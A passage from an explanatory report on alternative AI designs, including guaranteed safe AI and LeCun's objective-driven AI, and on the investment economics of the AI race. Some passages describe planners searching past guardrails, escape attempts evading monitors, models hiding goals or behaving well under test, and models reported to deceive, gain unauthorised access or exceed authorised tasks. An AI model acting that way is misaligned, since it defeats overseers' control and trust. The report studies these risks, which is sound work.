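In 2024, a team led by David Dalrymple and including Bengio proposed another approach, called guaranteed safe AI, which requires mathematical proof that an AI system's actions are safe. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in that world model.

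Suppose an AI system writes a program to control a large battery, and the specification is that the charge must never exceed 100%. The program charges the battery only when the sensor reads below 85%. According to the world model, the sensor is wrong by at most 2 percentage points, and an hour of charging adds at most 10. The true charge is therefore below 87% when an hour of charging starts and below 97% when it ends. This argument covers every possible sequence of readings, which no number of tests could do.

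In guaranteed safe AI, a small, simple verifier can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program. That AI could be a transformer, even a misaligned one. The approach is therefore a way to use a model safely, and it could work with almost any architecture.

However, the proof guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. If a fault lets the battery gain 15 points in an hour, the charge could reach almost 102%, and the proof would still be mathematically correct. In a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argued that researchers can't describe people, biology or society precisely enough to prove anything useful about the most serious threats. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would need a reliable model of what the sequence does in the human body.

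Engineers have already proved important properties of real software. In 2009, an Australian team verified seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of work. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, so verification should take much less work. Better proof writing helps less with the world model, because a proof can't show that its assumptions are true.

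The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach. Its intended uses include electricity grids, which are a sensible place to start because engineers already have good mathematical models of them. But success there would be weak evidence that the approach could contain a general-purpose agent with internet access.

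### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks that language models can't be made reliably safe because there will always be prompts that their safety training didn't cover. He proposed an alternative in 2022 and now calls the approach objective-driven AI. The system uses a world model to predict the result of each possible plan, and picks the plan with the lowest total cost:

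total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

A robot carrying a cup might choose between a 10-second route that passes very close to a person and a 14-second route that doesn't. If each route's penalty is its time in seconds, plus a guardrail penalty of 100 for passing too close, the robot compares 110 with 14 and takes the longer route. The designers built the guardrail penalty into the choice of every plan, so no user instruction can remove it, whereas a language model's training only makes bad answers less likely.

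But the guardrail works only if the system detects the danger. LeCun's world models predict abstract vectors, so another learned component has to detect when a vector represents a robot close to a person. That component can make mistakes, and searching for the best plan makes its mistakes matter more. Suppose 1,000 plans would injure someone and the component misses 1% of them. Ten dangerous plans will look safe, and if one of them is the fastest, the robot will choose it. A more thorough search would find more of these missed plans.

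Scientist AI's guardrail could have the same weakness if a capable agent kept proposing actions until one got through. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand such pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They believe their predictor doesn't need a perfect definition because its training never pushes against the guardrail, but an agent under its supervision might push against it.

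Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a detailed criticism of LeCun's plan in 2023. He argued that it leaves out the hardest part, because nobody knows how to write a cost function that would make a very capable planner care about people. A rule against manipulating people is harder to write down than a rule about keeping a distance. Byrnes also thinks such a system could have reasons to stop people from changing its cost function.

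Current experiments don't test LeCun's safety claim. LeWorldModel, a small model he helped develop, scores a plan by how close it gets to the goal and has no guardrail objective. Researchers could add one and count how often the planner gets around it, which would take little compute with a model this small.

### Why an alternative could be more dangerous

Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, but other neglected designs could be harder to control than today's models. Some researchers want to build agents that learn as the brain does, continuously and from their own experience. Byrnes, who studies this kind of system, warned in 2025 that a brain-like method might go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little extra research or computing power. He also expects that much of today's safety work on language models would help little with brain-like systems.

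Continual learning would make testing harder even without such a jump. If a company spends two weeks testing a model that updates its weights every night, customers get a version 14 updates newer than the one the testers started with. If each of 10,000 customers has a separate version that learns from their work, the company can't test them all. An update that removes a dangerous behavior from one version won't necessarily reach the others.

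LeCun's design may have explicit guardrails, but its reasoning is hidden too, because it plans without writing out steps that people could check. People have weaker guarantees about how a language model will behave, but they can currently see more of how it reached a decision. Nobody knows whether strong guarantees or visible reasoning would matter more in highly capable systems.

A much more efficient architecture could also spread quickly, because companies could run it on chips they already own. Suppose a lab normally triples the computing power it uses for training each year. A design that needed a tenth as much for the same result would put the lab about two years ahead of schedule. Safety researchers would then have about two years less to study an unfamiliar system.

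This is a good argument against a sudden switch but a weaker one against research on alternatives. Many interpretability tools have needed few changes to work on small state-space models, so researchers wouldn't always have to start again. Early studies could show which tools fail before anyone builds a very capable version. They could also make the switch happen sooner if they reveal how to make the new design work. That gives funders some reason to prefer designs like Scientist AI, whose developers make safety the main goal, over designs expected only to improve efficiency.

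### Who pays for safer designs

Philanthropists were the first to fund LawZero, which started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). A grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total above $35 million by August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*).

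Governments promised much more. By February 2026, Canada had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany promised C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be lower.

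The table compares this with other funding. The dollar figures for government money are approximate.

| Recipient | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, by August 2025 | over $35 million | Philanthropists |
| LawZero, promised in September 2026 | up to about $215 million | Canada and Germany |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | about $80 million | UK government |
| AMI Labs, first round | $1.03 billion | Commercial investors |
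| All neolabs pursuing general intelligence | about $15 billion | Commercial investors |
| Anthropic, May 2026 round | $65 billion | Commercial investors |

The first three amounts add up to about $330 million, or 0.5% of what Anthropic raised in that one round. AMI Labs raised three times as much and is the only company here whose founder makes a comparable safety argument for its design, but its investors were also paying for the prospect of useful robots. The $330 million leaves out other safety-motivated projects, but even ten times that amount would be far less than the neolabs have raised.

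LawZero doesn't need to match a frontier lab to test its main ideas, but it would struggle to build a competing model, because the whole government commitment might pay for only one attempt. Donated computing power helps, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation from Nvidia in July but didn't say how much it was worth.

Government support also comes with other aims. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero in an agreement that is largely about reducing dependence on foreign technology. LawZero says it is a non-profit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure, but it now relies on two governments for most of its announced funding. If those governments came to value a competitive national model more than a safe one, LawZero could find it harder to stay independent.

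### How to test safety at equal capability

A weak model can look safe because it can't do much. Suppose one model completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and causes harm in eight cases, while an alternative completes 400 and causes harm in five. The alternative causes less harm in total, but more for each task it completes. Researchers would have to train both designs until they were about equally capable, then compare them on the same tasks with the same tools. They would also need to train each design several times, because one unusually good or bad run could skew the comparison.

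The guardrail is the easiest place to start with Scientist AI. Researchers could train a predictor and an ordinary language model of the same size on the same sources, and have both judge the actions of the same AI agent. They would set the thresholds so that each blocked, say, 1% of harmless actions, then count how many harmful ones each let through. In a second round, the agent would propose 1,000 versions of each harmful action and use whichever the guardrail rated safest. If the predictor's advantage disappeared in that round, the predictor would offer little protection against an agent that searches for ways past it.

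Such a test could be fairly small at first. In the weakest sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute used, 45% of one model's escape attempts got past the monitor. If a new guardrail halved that rate, about 65 attempts against each guardrail would usually be enough to show it. But guardrails are hardest to compare on the rarest and most serious failures. If the existing guardrail missed only 1% of harmful actions, showing that a new one missed half as many would take about 4,700 harmful actions for each.

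Testing for hidden goals needs a different experiment, because a model might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask other teams to find it. Anthropic did this with a language model in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Repeating this with equally capable models of different designs would show whether one design is easier to inspect. An advantage that held or grew as the models got larger would be much better evidence than any of these designs has now.

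## How investment affects the race between AI companies

Careful safety tests take time, and a company that stops to run them may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason AI companies may invest too little in safety. Economists model the problem as a race, which helps separate the pressure investors add from the pressure competition would create anyway.

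### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

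A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

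Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e. The chance of a disaster in each case is:

nobody knows any capability: 1 − µ/(en)

each team knows its own: 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

everyone knows everything: 1 − µ / (e(n + 1))

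For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, these equal 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3. The formulas hold only while µ is fairly small, and the last two rows of the table also use the paper's formulas for larger values of µ.

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
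| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between teams makes it safer. But more teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

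In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to skip precautions.

Sharing the winnings would also reduce the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If, more simply, the winner of the two-team race gave a third of the prize to the loser, losing would be worth half as much as winning, so e would fall from 1 to 0.5. With public capabilities and µ = 1, the risk would drop from 67% to 42%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.17 to 0.29.

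### When rivals can respond

These teams choose their level of safety once and never react to each other, whereas real companies can watch a rival and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and would end both firms' profits.

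A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then decide what self-interested firms do:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above 1, all-out racing isn't stable, because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival doesn't. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

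In one example from this middle range, a firm earns 0.40 if both firms start level and keep to the safe pace, and 0.345 if both race. If a firm has a small lead and its rival will never slow down, it earns 0.340 by slowing down alone. That is only 1.5% less than it would earn by racing, but the difference is enough to keep it racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of knowing rivals' progress. If firms can hide new models for a while, one of them can build a large lead before the others respond, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. The results differ because firms in this model can use information to punish cheating, while teams in the 2013 model use it only to decide how much risk to take. AI companies respond to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose what their unreleased models can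 do.

In this model, investors affect the race through their patience. If the danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety, firms that care less about distant profits are more likely to race. A venture fund with a ten-year life therefore has more reason to favour speed than an endowment meant to last at least a century.

### How much comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives the race. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. A lab accepts another month only if the month lowers the cumulative danger by at least:

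racing lab: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

all labs under a common rule: r

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing lab demands 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which is 33 times what the labs would demand under a common rule.

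| Scenario | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers aren't forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's worked example, and Gan sets κ at the value that makes three labs race that fast. These assumptions partly determine the finding that the prize drives most of the race. With a 25% catastrophe risk at full speed, removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with over 90% in the main case.

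The discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, is also low for this industry. If investors demanded 2% a month and nothing else changed, a racing lab would demand 13.5% instead of 8.25%. Labs under a common rule would demand 2% instead of 0.25%, so impatient investors would make even a perfectly coordinated industry move faster.

### What a shared architecture changes

Companies that use the same basic design are less likely to be far apart in capability. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to a smaller µ, which increases the danger. With two teams, full enmity and public capabilities, cutting µ from 3 to 1 raises the risk from 30% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little.

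The market for language models looks competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that the largest provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, was about 0.115, roughly what nine companies of equal size would produce. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models, so its data probably make the whole market look more competitive than it is.

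Fast copying could instead slow the race. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. A shared architecture brings the industry a little closer to this, because a rival can use an improvement to attention without rebuilding its whole model. But copying takes time, and a lead has value until rivals finish copying it. At Gan's value of κ, a one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 35%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the shorter lead would be worth about $17 billion and the longer one about $218 billion.

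Rivals also can't copy a lab's data centres. Even if they soon match its research, the lab can still lead by buying more computing power than they can afford, and investors matter most in this part of the race. A shared architecture therefore shifts some of the competition from ideas to capital, though not all of it, because labs still keep valuable data and training methods secret.

Automated research could make capital matter even more. If AI does most of the research, a company can do more of it by buying more chips, without first having to hire more people. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves.

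### How investors can press for speed

Investors put pressure on a private lab when it needs another funding round. In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A lab that needs to win over investors has an obvious reason to want an impressive new model.

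However, a company as valuable as OpenAI can disappoint new investors without much extra dilution. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to give up about 1.6% of its shares, and at half that valuation about 3%. Existing shareholders would mind the paper loss far more than the extra dilution. A neolab that needs to sell a fifth of its shares in every round has much less freedom to disappoint investors.

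Once a company is listed on a stock market, investors price it every day. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

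OpenAI hasn't listed yet. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a delay. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said the company wouldn't rush to list, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Customers can switch to a competitor when a lab falls behind, even if the lab's investors are patient. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users preferring OpenAI's Astra to some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months, but the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. A lab that delayed its best model for safety reasons could also see slower growth and a lower valuation.

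Money can also make it easier for a lab to wait. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, nearly twice what it has to pay for computing over the following year. It could get through a slow quarter or two without asking investors for more money.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic designed its governance to limit what shareholders can demand. In the S-1 it filed on October 26, 2026, the company says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

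| Holder | Voting power | Financial return from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| Company owned by the seven founders (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | One vote per share | Yes |
| Mostly strategic business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
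| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | None |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Even if every public shareholder wanted faster releases, they could not elect a board that would order them. Suppliers that have invested in the company, such as Google and Amazon, may have great influence through their contracts, but business partners' shares normally carry no votes.

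This protection depends heavily on the founders. Mowshowitz says they can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust looks more like an ordinary good-governance body than one focused on AI safety. The founders also own shares that rise in value if the company does well. The structure therefore protects their judgement from other investors' pressure but doesn't ensure they will choose caution.

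The duty to balance interests is fairly weak too. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so the people a dangerous model might harm can't. The duty mainly serves to legally protect directors who choose to give up profit for safety.

Even so, some analysts expected the structure to lower the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount a public benefit corporation's stock. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. The first-day jump shows that investors were willing to pay a lot for shares with little power, but not what they would have paid without the trust.

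### What the prospectus warns about

In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) sees a growing conflict between having the best models and keeping them safe once public investors start pushing for better ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models. It also warns that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

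Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

These warnings are useful, but they are weak evidence that investors will demand caution. American companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to anyone but investors. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

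### Signs of pressure and restraint

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest case of a lab loosening a promise because of competition. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

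The policy now makes delay depend on what competitors do. These commitments apply to models that can replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
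| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitments don't cover the most worrying case in race models, in which rivals are close and some are careless. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside these commitments, but doesn't promise to. Its first commitment resembles the public-information race in the 2013 model, where a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. The conditions for pausing could therefore soon matter in practice.

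Anthropic's change to its safety promises is good evidence that competition affects such promises, but weaker evidence that investors do. Anthropic attributed the change to other developers' behaviour and made it eight months before filing for a stock market listing. Investors may have influenced the change indirectly, since they funded Anthropic's competitors.

The best example of restraint is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at the time, so it had a strong incentive to show investors a new model.

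The delay was fairly short, though, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case shows that a lab under financial pressure can delay a model it considers substandard by a month or two. It would be much harder for a company to hold back its best model for a year while rivals kept releasing theirs. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for the delay.

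### Do investors punish delay?

There is little direct evidence of how investors would react if an AI company delayed releasing a model. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell in June after reports that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing. But the reaction to a delayed listing is almost no guide to how investors would react to a delayed model.

OpenAI's fundraising is no easier to interpret. Investors showed less interest than the company had hoped in the months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they might have objected to the price, preferred Anthropic's shares or worried about OpenAI's legal problems. They might also have seen the shelved model as a sign that the company's research was in trouble, and so reacted to the model's failure rather than to OpenAI's caution in shelving it.

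Some analysts treat unsafe AI as a financial risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that failures could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of business customers' trust. On this view, a delay that prevents a serious accident could raise a company's value. But this reasoning applies only to accidents that the company would survive and have to pay for.

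Anthropic's listing makes possible a better test of how investors react to safety delays. On the day the company announces a delay, researchers could compare the change in its share price with the changes at other technology companies. They would need several announcements, because normal price changes could easily hide the effect. If a $2 trillion company's market value typically moves 2%, or $40 billion, in a day, a $10 billion reaction to one delay would be too small to detect reliably.

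### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mostly protect the leading companies and their profits.

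On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

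Whatever the suit's merits, it reflects a real economic problem, which is that an agreement to develop AI more slowly can look much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. Gan's common rule, for example, sets the pace that maximises the labs' combined value and leaves out what customers gain or lose. A slower pace might benefit the public much more than it harms customers, but a court couldn't assume so just because the companies agreed to it.

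Companies might avoid the legal problem by slowing down independently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. But each has to see what the other is doing, and if rivals exchanged secret plans directly, that could also raise antitrust questions. It would be legally safer for outside evaluators to publish limited information about every lab. Most antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

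The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

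Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the accord, though audits could make it less dangerous. In the model, if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though labs would also put more into capability research. The model treats safety and speed as separate choices, but real audits can delay releases, so the accord might slow companies slightly.

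In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed binding rules instead, including outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law that applies to every lab would avoid most of the antitrust problem. It would also protect a cautious lab from investors who ask why it is slower than its rivals.

### How investors could encourage caution

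Investors who own several labs may already have a reason to prefer a slower race. In Gan's model, someone with equal stakes in all three labs gains nothing when one takes the prize from another but loses everything in a catastrophe, so they would want the common pace. Large index funds and some venture firms are close to this position. Nvidia also invests in several labs, but it earns more if they all buy chips quickly.

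Disclosure would let such investors act on what they want. The Morningstar analyst wants Anthropic to report its testing, monitoring and serious safety incidents. Chakravorti goes further and proposes a second prospectus about risks to the public. Anthropic already publishes redacted risk reports, shows the full versions to at least 200 employees, and lets its trust request an outside review. If investors required similar reports from every lab, they could tell whether a lab is slow because it is careful or because its research has failed.

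Legal liability would make unsafe releases more expensive, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but shareholders' expected loss from liability is at most 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. A $50 billion delay that removed the danger would save society far more than it cost, but shareholders would lose money on it. Liability works better for smaller accidents, as long as victims can trace the harm to a particular company.

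Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer can charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it until it improves its controls. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and the chance of a claim is 1%, a fair premium is $10 million whether the accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. The lab would save nothing on its premium by making the worst accidents less severe.

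Shareholder votes are the weakest tool at Anthropic, because the company's structure stops shareholders from demanding either speed or caution. They could still use a vote to embarrass the board, or sell their shares. Investors have more power before they invest, when they can make safety tests or incident reports a condition of the deal. OpenAI was still looking for up to $20 billion in December 2026, so its prospective investors could ask for such terms now.
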